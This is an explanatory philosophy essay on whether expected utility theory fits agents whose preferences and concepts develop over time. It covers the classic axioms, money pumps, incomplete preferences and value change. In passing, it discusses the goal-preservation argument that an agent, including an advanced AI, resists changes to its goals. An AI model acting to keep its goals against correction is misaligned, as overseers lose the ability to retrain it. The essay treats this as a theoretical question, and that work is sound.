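# Does Expected Utility Theory Apply to Agents That Develop Over Time?

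## Expected utility theory and what it holds fixed

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and in much of philosophy. Under the theory, a rational agent ranks its options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. A utility is a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, and an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Stefánsson writes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that neoclassical economists use the theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices.

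The formula applies to an agent that already has preferences and knows what the possibilities are. People acquire both over time. A five-year-old has no ranking of careers, and a retired engineer may discover a way of living that she had never considered and has no opinion about. People who agree that the theory does not fit the five-year-old may still disagree about the engineer. Whether the theory fails only while an agent is growing up, or continues to fail afterwards for the same reasons, depends largely on exactly what it assumes.

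### The axioms and a small lottery

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known foundation in 1944. They began with preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield one of several prizes with known probabilities, and imposed four conditions, or axioms. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson set these out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
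- **Transitivity.** An agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good, for the agent, as B for certain.
- **Independence.** An agent that likes B at least as much as A still does so when each comes inside a lottery with the same chance of the same third prize.

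The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the method with holidays. A traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. Her ordering leaves open whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose this happens at a chance of 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, and then

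u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

Bangkok's utility of 3/4 can now be used to predict her choices about other lotteries. She should refuse to trade Bangkok for an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff, which has an expected utility of 1/2, but she should accept a nine-in-ten chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, which has an expected utility of 0.9. The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4 and every choice stays the same.

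Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over all the lotteries built from a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks those lotteries, by expected utility, in the same order as the agent does. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and this one is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Philosophers call the result a representation theorem because it lets an observer represent the agent as maximizing expected utility. The utilities describe preferences the traveller already has, so she doesn't need to compute averages or have the number 3/4 in mind.

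Completeness is the axiom that a young agent most obviously breaks. Even an adult may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality does not oblige anyone to have such a view. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in asking for less: it should be possible to fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms. A child's preferences, which are mostly gaps, could pass that test. (Transitivity has a separate defence, the money pump, a series of trades each acceptable to the agent that together leave it with a sure loss.)

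### What Savage and Jeffrey changed

Lotteries come with their probabilities attached. A mountaineer who is deciding whether to try for the summit has to supply her own, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) extended the theory to people in her position. Savage separated states of the world, over which the agent has no control, from outcomes, which are what the agent cares about. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for instance, assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a very comfortable one to no rain. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy six axioms, they determine a unique probability function P over states and a utility function u over outcomes, and the agent ranks each act f by

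U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)), summed over the states s.

So an agent's preferences alone are enough to recover both her beliefs and her desires. But this requires outcomes to include everything that matters to her. If she likes lemonade better on hot days, the outcome "I drink lemonade" must become "I drink lemonade in hot weather", and if company matters too, the outcome must also specify who she is with. An agent who is still finding out what matters to her cannot specify outcomes this fully. Her preferences must also cover every assignment of outcomes to states, including the absurd act that yields lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold.

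Jeffrey (1965) dropped the division between states, acts and outcomes. In his version, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem, the agent has beliefs and desires about one kind of thing, propositions, and an act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the ways in which p could be true, weighted by how likely each way is given p:

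Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p).

These ways need not be final outcomes, since each can divide further. Jeffrey's agent therefore never has to say what it ultimately cares about. This only partly helps agents that do not yet know. Bolker's theorem assumes an "atomless Boolean algebra", a set of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not" in which every member splits into finer ones. It also assumes that the agent can rank every proposition to which it gives a probability above zero. The algebra must contain from the start every distinction the agent will ever draw.

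| | Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Savage | Jeffrey–Bolker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | Lotteries over outcomes | Acts, i.e. all assignments of outcomes to states | Propositions |
| Source of the probabilities | The lottery itself | The agent's preferences, uniquely | The agent's preferences, in general not uniquely |
| What must be there beforehand | The outcomes | The states, and outcomes complete in every respect that matters | The whole algebra |

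### Small worlds, and three things that stay put

Savage did not regard his theory as universal. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a "small world", and Binmore complains that modern Bayesians do so all the time. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term through two proverbs that Savage used. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges that you cannot cross before you come to them.

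Savage's restriction to small worlds concerns decision problems and has little to do with the agent's age. A ten-year-old deciding whether to draw a card is more or less in a small world, while a sixty-year-old deciding whether to emigrate is not. So the restriction does not by itself favour either answer to the question of whether expected utility theory applies to agents that develop over time.

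The overview *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* notes that the main representation theorems differ in their constraints and their ontologies (the kinds of thing they take to exist), but all show that sufficiently rich and coherent preferences can be represented numerically. The theorems also all assume a fixed set of possibilities, whether outcomes, states or propositions, that is never expanded or subdivided. They assume one agent with a single preference ordering over that set, and they don't explain how the agent came to have it.

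The theorems allow an agent's preferences to change over time. A person could satisfy every axiom on Monday and again on Tuesday with quite different preferences, and each theorem would apply to her on both days. None of the theorems includes a condition linking the two days. The usual way to add one is to update probabilities on new evidence by Bayes' rule and keep utilities constant. Much of the dispute about developing agents is about this added condition.

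### Describing, prescribing and explaining

Calling expected utility theory adequate can mean that an agent's choices fit the theory, that they ought to fit it, or that something inside the agent works like a set of probabilities and utilities and produces the choices. The theory can be adequate in one of these senses but not in another.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the classic example in the early 1950s. In a version with 100 tickets, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many take the certain money. The same people then choose between a gamble that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many pick the second. No utility function over sums of money fits both choices. The first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01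 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

The theory is wrong as a description of these people when outcomes are counted in dollars. It may still be right as a norm, if they are making a mistake. Or perhaps they are not making a mistake, because ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than just ending up with nothing, and their choices are consistent once the outcomes are described in that much detail. But an observer who may split outcomes at will can make almost any behaviour look consistent, which weakens this defence.

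Whether an agent satisfies the axioms also depends on what a preference is. For economists of the "revealed preference" school, a preference is just a disposition to choose. A child who has no opinion about two after-school clubs and wanders into one therefore satisfies completeness, because she did choose. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, so they would say the same child violates the axiom. Even if an agent's choices obey every axiom, as those of a shopper who buys whatever is on her grandmother's list may do, the utility function that fits them won't necessarily explain why she makes them.

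### Learning, noticing and changing one's mind

An agent can also change in several ways, which test different parts of the theory. Suppose the traveller reads a forecast of heavy rain in Cardiff. She had already considered rain a possibility, so she raises its probability and perhaps books Bangkok. She has learned a fact, and expected utility theory with Bayes' rule can easily account for this kind of change.

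Now suppose a friend mentions that she could spend the fortnight repairing dry-stone walls with a crew of volunteers. She had never thought of this option, even as an unlikely one. Or suppose she reads that holiday lets are pushing residents out of central Amsterdam, and begins to care about the difference between hotels and flats, which she had not considered in her planning. These are cases of awareness growth, in which she comes to consider an option or a distinction that she had not conceived of before. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), count an agent as aware of a possibility if and only if the agent could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By that definition, when she clicks "book" she is unaware even of something she would remember after ten minutes' thought.

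Five years later she has lost her taste for cities without learning anything new about the three. This is preference change, because she orders the same possibilities differently. Awareness growth changes the set of possibilities itself, so her old utility function assigns no value to the new item. Real episodes mix the two. For example, a fortnight of walling might put her off cities.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

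The question of whether expected utility theory applies to agents that develop over time takes its present form from a 2023 dialogue between Nora Ammann and Mateusz Bagiński, *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*. The two describe much of it as "creative speculation", and it is best read as a statement of positions with little evidence for any of them.

Bagiński starts from the familiar picture in which beliefs respond to evidence and preferences mostly stay as they are. A rational agent should resist most changes to its preferences, since changing them usually makes its present ones less likely to be satisfied. He allows exceptions, such as a compromise between agents with conflicting aims, or the discovery that the world is so unlike what the agent expected that it must abandon its old concepts. Ammann objects that expected utility theory idealizes away the limits of real agents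 and gives only a "static picture" of them, with no account of how their values arise and operate. She also dislikes that the theory encourages people to infer an agent's values from its choices and then cite those values as the cause of the same choices.

In reply, Bagiński borrows two defences from Bayesian epistemology, the theory of rational belief, which also assumes an impossibly perfect reasoner. Expected utility theory might be an ideal that real agents can approach but not reach, or a simplified model, like that of an ideal gas, to which one adds detail case by case. These are reasonable defences of the theory as a norm or an approximate description, but they do little to support it as an explanation of how agents work, which is what Ammann mainly wants.

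She separates two versions of her criticism. On the weak thesis, expected utility theory fails while an agent is growing up but is adequate afterwards. On the strong thesis, which she holds, the theory is inadequate throughout the agent's life, for the same reasons and in the same ways as during growing up. She holds the strong thesis because agents keep meeting things towards which they have not yet formed any evaluative stance, and because the process by which they develop continues after they have grown up. She does not conclude that the theory is worthless. A follow-up essay, *three types of constraints in the space of agents*, treats decision theory as the study of one kind of constraint on agents, the constraint of reason, alongside natural selection and the conditions for persisting as a thing at all.

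Ammann concedes that some agents will at some point reach a set of concepts that they keep until they die. These concepts need not be complete or correct, only sufficient for whatever the agents still have to deal with. How often real agents go through an ontological crisis (a change in basic concepts that leaves old values without clear objects), or a smaller version of one, is therefore an empirical question. Ammann bets that it happens often, and she expects even highly advanced AI systems to remain open to changes in their values. But if some agents do stop encountering things that unsettle their concepts, her argument from novelty no longer applies to them, and the strong thesis has to rest on the developmental process alone. It is then unclear why a process that no longer alters an agent's preferences should make the theory inadequate for that agent.

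### Positions in between

The strong thesis makes two claims, one about how long expected utility theory fails and one about why. A reader can accept one and reject the other.

The theory's limits might persist but shrink. An agent could keep meeting new considerations throughout its life, with each one prompting a smaller revision than the last. The theory would never be strictly adequate, but its error could become too small to matter, and in practice this would be hard to distinguish from the weak thesis. Evidence that revisions get smaller or rarer with experience would support this possibility, but showing only that they still occur would not settle whether the limits shrink.

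Or the limits might persist for other reasons. An adult whose values have long been settled can still make Allais's pair of choices, or lack the time and memory to compare all her options. Ammann's complaint about idealization is partly about limits of this kind, since a shortage of computing power would constrain an agent whether or not its values were still forming. Evidence of adult inconsistency therefore supports the strong thesis less than it seems to. One would have to show that the inconsistency comes from unfinished values and resembles that of the young in its causes as well as its effects.

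Another possibility is that the theory fails only where an agent is still revising their concepts, at whatever age. An agent could then be mature in some areas of life and not in others. A woman of sixty may have orderly preferences about groceries but hardly any about how much treatment she would want if she developed dementia. Even if a laboratory test showed that her choices among snacks were coherent, it would be poor evidence about her choices in medicine. This position is the closest to Savage's own restriction of the theory to small worlds, but it adds that worlds can change size. Years of practice make some of them small, and a diagnosis or an invention can make a small one large again.

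## The case that maturing agents come to fit expected utility theory

Defenders of the weak thesis usually argue that maturing should bring an agent's preferences into line with the axioms because preferences that violate them cost the agent money.

### A money pump with three goods

Suppose a girl prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and would pay a penny to swap any of them for the one she prefers to it. She starts with an apple, and a trader makes her three offers. (The goods and the fee come from Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023).)

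| Offer | She hands over | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and 1p | Banana | 1p |
| 2 | Banana and 1p | Carrot | 2p |
| 3 | Carrot and 1p | Apple | 3p |

She now has the apple she started with and three pennies less. She wanted every swap, and the trader never lied to her. After a hundred rounds she has lost £3. No utility function fits her preferences, because such a function would have to rank the apple below the banana, the banana below the carrot and the carrot below the apple.

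If she sees the offers coming, and the series ends as soon as she refuses one, she can escape. She knows that if she had the carrot, she would buy back the apple. Accepting the carrot would therefore leave her with the apple, which she likes less than the banana she already has. So she stops at the banana, having paid a penny for it.

But a cleverer trader can use her foresight against her. He offers her an apple for a penny. If she declines, he will offer her a free carrot, and if she declines that too, she may choose freely between the apple and a banana. She reasons backwards from the last step, where she would take the banana. Declining the carrot therefore means getting a banana, and she prefers the carrot. So declining the first offer means getting a carrot, and she prefers the apple even at the cost of a penny. She pays, although she could have had the apple for nothing by declining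 twice and then choosing it. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) makes foresight part of the definition. A money-pump argument must show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what decision problem she was facing.

If the girl notices what is happening, she has a reason to change by her own standards, because she would rather have an apple and three pennies than just an apple. Dropping any one of her three preferences would break the cycle and stop the loss. Some philosophers add that the loss is only a symptom, and that she would be irrational even in a town without traders, because her preferences rank the same goods inconsistently.

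If similar arguments supported the other axioms, they would amount to a theory of maturing, in which agents notice that they lose things through their inconsistencies, and correct those inconsistencies. Bales sets out a version about advanced AI systems, which he traces to Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It holds that developers will put great effort into making such systems competent, that competent systems will not be open to money pumps, and that they will therefore behave as if they maximized expected utility. But Bales points out that nobody has produced a money pump against agents who violate the continuity axiom. The nearest thing involves an agent who pays a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and would pay the same penny to avoid a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. She is not certain to lose anything she could have kept, though her choices may look strange. A parent who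 felt this way about the death of a child might see nothing to correct.

### Keeping the goals one has

A money pump gives an agent a reason to change its preferences. According to the goal-preservation argument, usually credited to Omohundro and already familiar from Bagiński, an agent also has a reason to stop changing them, because it can judge new goals only by its present ones. For example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and does not now want them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the argument briefly in a comment on Anna Salamon's *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, which appeared around the start of 2025. He writes that smart agents mostly modify themselves because they planned to, and that an agent that cares about something will give a low score to any plan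 to stop caring about it.

This suits the weak thesis well. A small child cannot foresee how school and friends will change her tastes, and could not prevent the change if she did. An adult has some control over such influences. If control is what matters, values should shift freely in childhood and then settle, after which constant utilities would be a fair assumption.

The argument has exceptions. Byrnes takes several from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: an agent might change its goals because others can read its mind and will treat it better if it does, because it has goals about what kind of agent to be, or because its present goals use too much storage. Salamon adds the case of a mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics. It might do best by creating researchers who love mathematics in general, since supervising them closely would take too many resources. People commonly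 have goals about what kind of person to be, and these may well keep an adult's values changing.

A more serious difficulty is that an agent that wants to preserve its goals has as much reason to keep preferences that violate expected utility theory as ones that satisfy it. Bales imagines an AI system with cyclic preferences designing a successor without them. The successor will pay to exchange one good for another that the designer likes less. If the designer cares what its successor ends up with, it will think the successor is paying to make things worse. The girl at the market has the same problem. If she drops her preference for apples over carrots, her future self will keep a carrot when offered an apple, though she now prefers the apple. The other two ways of removing the cycle would also deprive her of something she now wants.

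So the two arguments conflict. The girl can still decide that one small sacrifice is better than losing pennies for ever, but whether she is right depends on how often she meets traders. Stability by itself doesn't favour expected utility theory either. Byrnes thinks many wants, perhaps most, survive reflection, including wants about following norms or being helpful.

### Value systematization

Neither argument describes how values become orderly. Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety and forecasting, proposes a process in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematizes its values when it starts treating them as examples or special cases of simpler and broader values. Ngo compares this to the history of science, in which Newtonian mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity. His human examples include a child's wish to win games growing into a wish for large-scale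 achievement, and separate worries about damage to nature growing into an identity as an environmentalist.

Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, his term for keeping the values one already has. Utilitarians strongly favor simplicity. They start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about total welfare, which leads them to accept conclusions that most people reject. Values can also become narrower, as when someone who cared about friendship in general comes to care mostly about a few particular friends.

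Systematizing could fill gaps in a preference ordering. Someone with one rule against lying and another against hurting friends can't rank her options when a friend who has written a terrible novel asks what she thinks of it. If she comes to see both rules as forms of respect for people, she may be able to rank them.

A commenter called Thane objects that an agent who values X, Y and Z has no reason to start caring instead about W, a simple principle that generates all three. The agent might use W as a shortcut, while checking from time to time that it still served X, Y and Z. On Thane's account, people who come to care about W for its own sake have forgotten that it was a shortcut. Ngo answers that the original values were never fully defined. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms suited their environments. Afterwards, they mostly discovered that the idea had been muddled,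 rather than replacing it. Likewise, a person with an unexamined rule against lying often can't say what counts as a lie.

Thane replies that people with clashing rules hesitate but then act, so one could model each rule as a utility function and add the functions up. Ngo thinks this does not solve the problem, because the choice in a clash will depend on exactly how one specifies each function, and the original rules do not determine that.

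Other commenters doubt that maturing works this way. One suggests that people can resolve clashes by adding exceptions, and compares moral growth to learning chess, where an expert's rules become finer and more tacit with practice. Another asks why people shouldn't just follow whichever intuition feels stronger at the time, as they often do. A third cites Jonathan Haidt's interviews about harmless but disgusting acts, in which the people who tried to ground everything in harm were mostly educated Westerners. If that is right, systematizing is a habit that some people pick up at university. A commenter called Jan suspects that many self-described hardcore utilitarians have a verbal part that is fighting, and sometimes suppressing, the rest of them.

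Ngo agrees that his idea is very speculative. He also notes that people rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food, which suggests that the process would leave large areas of preference unchanged. In his best answer to Thane, he says that agents systematize partly because their concepts are incomplete, which he thinks is true of every agent. This creates a further problem for the weak thesis, because an adult who meets a new kind of case would then have to systematize again. Systematization may well make a person's values more orderly with age, but Ngo doesn't explain when it ends.

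### How much pressure is there to be coherent?

Bales doubts that even a very capable agent would remove every inconsistency that a money pump could exploit. To run the pump, somebody has to know the agent's preferences, have the right goods and want to exploit the agent. Exploiters usually have easier methods. Fraudsters lie, employers use their economic power, and investors profit from knowing more about the market. An agent that satisfied every axiom would still be vulnerable to these methods, and it might do better to study finance than to check its preferences for cycles. Checking is also hard, and maximizing expected utility exactly becomes computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes enough states of the world.

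Bales points to company boards as evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be consistent, but if the three decide by majority, their board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Firms with boards like this have survived a good deal of competition. Bales also cites work by the psychologist Keith Stanovich suggesting that many nonhuman animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A possible explanation is that an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales admits that these arguments are "handwavey". But if this explanation is right, growing up could make a person less coherent in some respects, since an adult draws more distinctions than a child.

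He still thinks that pressure to avoid exploitation will tend to push agents towards approximating expected utility maximizers, especially in situations they meet often and where somebody is likely to exploit them. Applied to people, this predicts that they will come closer to fitting the theory in some areas, such as the weekly shopping, rather than in all areas.

### Preferences with gaps

A young agent's preferences have gaps as well as cycles, and the weak thesis requires both to disappear as the agent matures. Elliott Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that money pumps do not lead an agent to fill the gaps.

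His example is a person who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it to the album. But she may well still have no preference, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function represents her, because the egg would need the same utility as the album both with and without the dollar, yet she prefers the egg with the dollar. John Wentworth and David Lorell make the same point with pizza toppings in *Why Not Subagents?*. No utility function can represent someone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them.

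The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such people. The owner of the egg swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, and she ends up a dollar short. But her preferences don't make her accept either swap, whereas the girl at the market wanted each of hers. Thornley says she can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar. If her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards, this policy never requires her to act against a preference.

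Wentworth and Lorell had argued that agents with gaps in their preferences end up with strategies that are worse by their own standards. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen replies with a choice rule similar to Thornley's policy and proves that agents who use it and plan backwards avoid sure losses, even under uncertainty. The proofs require only Suzumura consistency rather than full transitivity. This condition forbids any cycle that contains a strict preference, such as the girl's, but allows gaps like the egg owner's. Preferences meet it exactly when their gaps can be filled to give a complete and transitive ordering, much as Jeffrey asked. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), Bradley holds that rationality requires nothing more of the structure of preferences.

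This is a serious setback for the weak thesis, because an agent can remove every feature of its preferences that a trader could use to force it to lose money and still not be an expected utility maximizer. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they do not apply as they stand to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

A commenter on Petersen's article objects that his rule only hides the problem, because the agent picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour the plan. Petersen already answers this in the article with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but the mule picked arbitrarily and would not have been wrong to go the other way. The article also covers agents that discover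 new options. Such a discovery can force the agent to choose between two things it cannot compare, when it knows it could have had something better than one of them. But Petersen proves, for cases without chance events, that however many choices the agent faces, some remain arbitrary.

Both sides have a point, which makes it hard to judge whether adults fit expected utility theory. A man of fifty who stands by his past choices may look like a utility maximizer to an observer, even if the gaps in his preferences are as wide as they were at twenty. That may be enough for someone who only wants to predict his behaviour. Bales, who is interested in prediction, suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds in that setting, though he does not argue for this.

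Suppose a coin toss has decided which box holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now offers the same chances as the right plus a dollar, which seems a good reason to take it. Yet however the coin fell, the owner doesn't prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she is rationally required to prefer the left box. If they are right, gaps in her preferences leave her less freedom with gambles than with plain swaps.

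### Trading back after a discovery

A commenter on Thornley's post proves a small theorem of roughly the kind that Thornley says does not exist. It states that if nobody can money-pump an agent, the moves between possible worlds that the agent will pay for never form a cycle. The commenter lists the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that the agent does not change over time, so the theorem does not cover developing agents.

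A woman swaps a flat in town for a cottage and pays £3,000 in fees. During the winter she finds that she misses hearing other people through the wall. It had not occurred to her that this could matter, since in the flat it was just noise. In spring she swaps back and pays another £3,000. She now has the flat she started with and £6,000 less, and her financial records alone would not distinguish her from the girl at the market.

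But the woman has not been irrational. The girl has all three of her preferences at once and will go round the same cycle again tomorrow. The woman preferred the cottage until she noticed something, and has preferred the flat since, so her preferences never formed a cycle. If someone offers her the cottage again, she will refuse.

Perhaps she should have allowed for unpleasant surprises and rented for a few months first, but she had no way to give a probability to this particular surprise. One could reply that she satisfied the axioms before the winter and again after it, which the theorems allow. But then the money pump gives her no reason to keep the same preferences from year to year, so it can't show that an adult's preferences will settle.

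Thornley's policy would have harmed her. Trading back would leave her with the flat she turned down but £6,000 poorer, which she likes less than the flat without that loss. The policy therefore forbids the trade and leaves her in a cottage she no longer wants. His proof that the policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences works only if those preferences don't change.

Discoveries like hers can be ordinary. A commenter on Salamon's post describes designing a vase that should be strong, light, cheap and beautiful. The designer doesn't know how much strength she would give up for lightness until she has several good vases in front of her, so the design process is partly an experiment to find out what she prefers. Another commenter answers that the axioms only constrain the structure of an agent's preferences and are not a method for making decisions. But the designer has no settled preferences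 for the axioms to constrain until the vases exist.

### What counts as an outcome

Salamon's post is about whether every mind becomes an expected utility maximizer once it is clever enough. She uses "VNM-agent", after von Neumann and Morgenstern, to mean an entity with a fixed utility function that always chooses whatever has the most expected utility. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks there is little doubt that clever enough minds become VNM-agents. He thinks the test for rationality in the relevant sense is roughly whether someone could money-pump you, which means taking your money through a series of trades that leaves you where you started. For example, he would not pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another one back, unless he really liked taxis. The agent need not know its utility function or calculate with it, and he grants that people and AI systems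 are many steps of reflection away from coherent values.

Byrnes calls this kind of argument circular. He says that money pumps would show that he should maximize expected utility if he cared only about the state of the world in the distant future, but he may also care about how he acts. If someone tells him that his behaviour can be exploited, he can answer that he still wants to behave that way. Habryka in effect grants this when he makes an exception for people who like taxis, since whether the round trip is a loss depends on what the passenger cares about.

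The obvious remedy is to let the utility function cover actions, journeys and anything else the agent might care about, but expected utility theory then fits any behavior. In Bales's example of the apple, the banana and the carrot, the girl may like bananas best at the first offer, carrots best at the second and apples best at the third. If so, she broke no axiom, and each time she paid for the fruit she liked best. More generally, any agent maximizes expected utility if we assign positive utility to each action it takes and zero to everything else, but this doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

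The weak thesis has trouble whether utilities apply only to future states of the world or to anything at all. If they apply only to future states, the theory has real content, but a reasonable adult may decline to follow it, and nothing yet shows that children ought to come to follow it as they grow up. If they apply to anything, an adult cannot help following the theory, but it already fits a five-year-old too, so growing up does not correct any failure to follow it.

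Bales avoids the problem by restricting the utility function to things the agent plausibly cares about. This seems right, and for people it is often feasible, since we know hardly anyone rides in taxis for the sake of it. But the restrictions have to come from knowledge of the particular agent, and they will become outdated if her concerns are still changing.

### Whether minds can grow up into something else

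Salamon proposes that expected utility maximization is one of several forms a mind can grow into. There may be several simple mathematical models of how to be a mind, each exact only under idealized conditions, like the frictionless planes of school physics. People can try to follow such a model, and those who do will get better at it, at least for a while. On this view, someone who calculates expected utilities may be imitating a theory she has read about, just as people picked up the concepts of game theory after about 1930.

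Salamon is tentative about the alternatives. Her main candidate is an economy, which has no fixed utility function because different people gain and lose influence over what it produces, yet becomes more capable over time. It also violates independence. If a flood becomes possible, people who fear floods spend money on defences, and if the flood never comes, they have less influence than they would have had. So the chance of a flood changes the economy's preferences even when there is no flood. Salamon admits she does not know how an economy would protect itself from thieves or invaders, but she also does not know how a utility maximizer would keep its own parts from acquiring new goals.

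In reply to Habryka, Salamon lists assumptions that she thinks people make when they apply the theorem to real minds. One is that a mind can choose anything without losing control of itself, although rulers who choose unpopular policies get thrown out and dieters lose control of their eating. Another is that an agent gains nothing by becoming a different sort of agent, although people win friends by adopting the ethics their friends admire. Habryka replies that only independence is an axiom and that the rest of her list is compatible with the theorem. He is right about the mathematics, but Salamon's point is about application, since the axioms concern an agent with persistent preferences and she doubts that real minds are such agents. A participant called Mateusz answers that without a persistent agent there is nothing to call rational or irrational. But his answer does not cover a person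 whose values are changing, because she is persistent in some respects and not in others.

Other commenters treat money pumps as one of several pressures on minds, alongside limited computing power and the advantages of being easy to cooperate with. One commenter suggests that a mind might become orderly in each area it leaves alone for long enough, without ever becoming orderly overall.

*We are confused about agency* says that expected utility maximization works quite well for ideal agents, but its author does not expect a clean theory of bounded agents, meaning those with limited time, memory and computing power. The essay compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles but many different mechanisms, so different models may suit different aspects of agency. A critic answers that the anomalies in expected utility theory are clues to a much better theory, as the anomalies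 in classical physics were before Einstein. Another adds that a proper theory of bounded agents should become the ideal theory as the limits are removed. The essay's author replies that this shows only what a clean theory would have to look like if one existed. Bales also recommends using several models, including expected utility theory, game theory and informal ideas about goals.

None of them claims that human adults are close to ideal agents. The weak thesis would require that claim if expected utility theory suits only ideal agents. Adults are still bounded agents, for example when they have an afternoon to choose between forty pension funds.

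## The argument from considerations that never stop arriving

With a month instead of an afternoon, an adult could probably rank the forty pension funds. Extra time would not help her rank a kind of fund that nobody has invented yet, or a way of growing old that she has never heard of. Ammann's first argument for the strong thesis is about things like these. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

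1. Agents keep meeting things towards which they have no evaluative stance, meaning no view of how good or bad these things are.
2. Expected utility theory needs the agent to have a stance towards every outcome.
3. Agents go on meeting such things after they have grown up.
4. So the theory's limit does not end when the agent has grown up either.

The claim that the theory needs a stance towards every outcome is the easiest to test, because the representation theorems cover only a fixed set of outcomes. But an agent does not break any axiom by being unaware of something outside that set. A traveller who has never heard of walling holidays, for example, does not violate transitivity as the girl with the apple, the banana and the carrot does. The theory does not cover walling until the traveller has thought about it, and then she can apply the theory again to a larger set of outcomes. How serious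 this limit is depends on how hard it is to reapply the theory and how often the agent has to.

Fitting a new option into existing preferences is sometimes easy. Someone who comes across a new flavour of ice cream can taste it and rank it somewhere between vanilla and pistachio. It is much harder when a discovery disrupts the concepts the agent used to frame its preferences.

### When old values lose their objects

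Bagiński notes in *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* that an agent in an ontological crisis must rework any preferences that depended on the concepts it gives up.

Suppose a collector gives a panel by a certain fifteenth-century master a utility of 1 and an imitation a utility of 0. Then historians show that the master never existed and that six people in one workshop painted the panels, often with several working on the same one. Taken literally, the collector's utility function now gives every panel 0, but he is unlikely to stop caring about paintings he has loved for thirty years.

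He could try to carry his utilities over by resemblance. For each panel x, he decides how well it matches each of his old categories, gives the matches weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

u(x) = w(master, x) × 1 + w(imitation, x) × 0.

A panel that matches "by the master" with a weight of 0.7 gets a utility of 0.7, but it is unclear how he should set the weights. A panel might score 0.9 if he goes by style and 0.2 if he goes by whose name was on the contract. He cannot use his old utility function to choose between these criteria, because he used to think that one man had both the style and the contract. The weights are not probabilities, since he may know exactly who painted every inch of the panel and still not know how much he wants it.

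Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, says that values framed in old concepts may be translatable into new ones, but that the translation can involve ambiguities or free choices. As a cautious alternative, he considers acting on the new understanding only where its consequences have a clear meaning in the old terms. The collector would then buy only panels that count as the master's on every reading. This protects his old values but leaves gaps in his preferences, because he no longer has a view about most of the panels on the market. He must either make a choice that his old preferences did not determine or accept an incomplete ordering. Thornley would not consider the gaps irrational, but no utility function would represent the collector's preferences while they had gaps.

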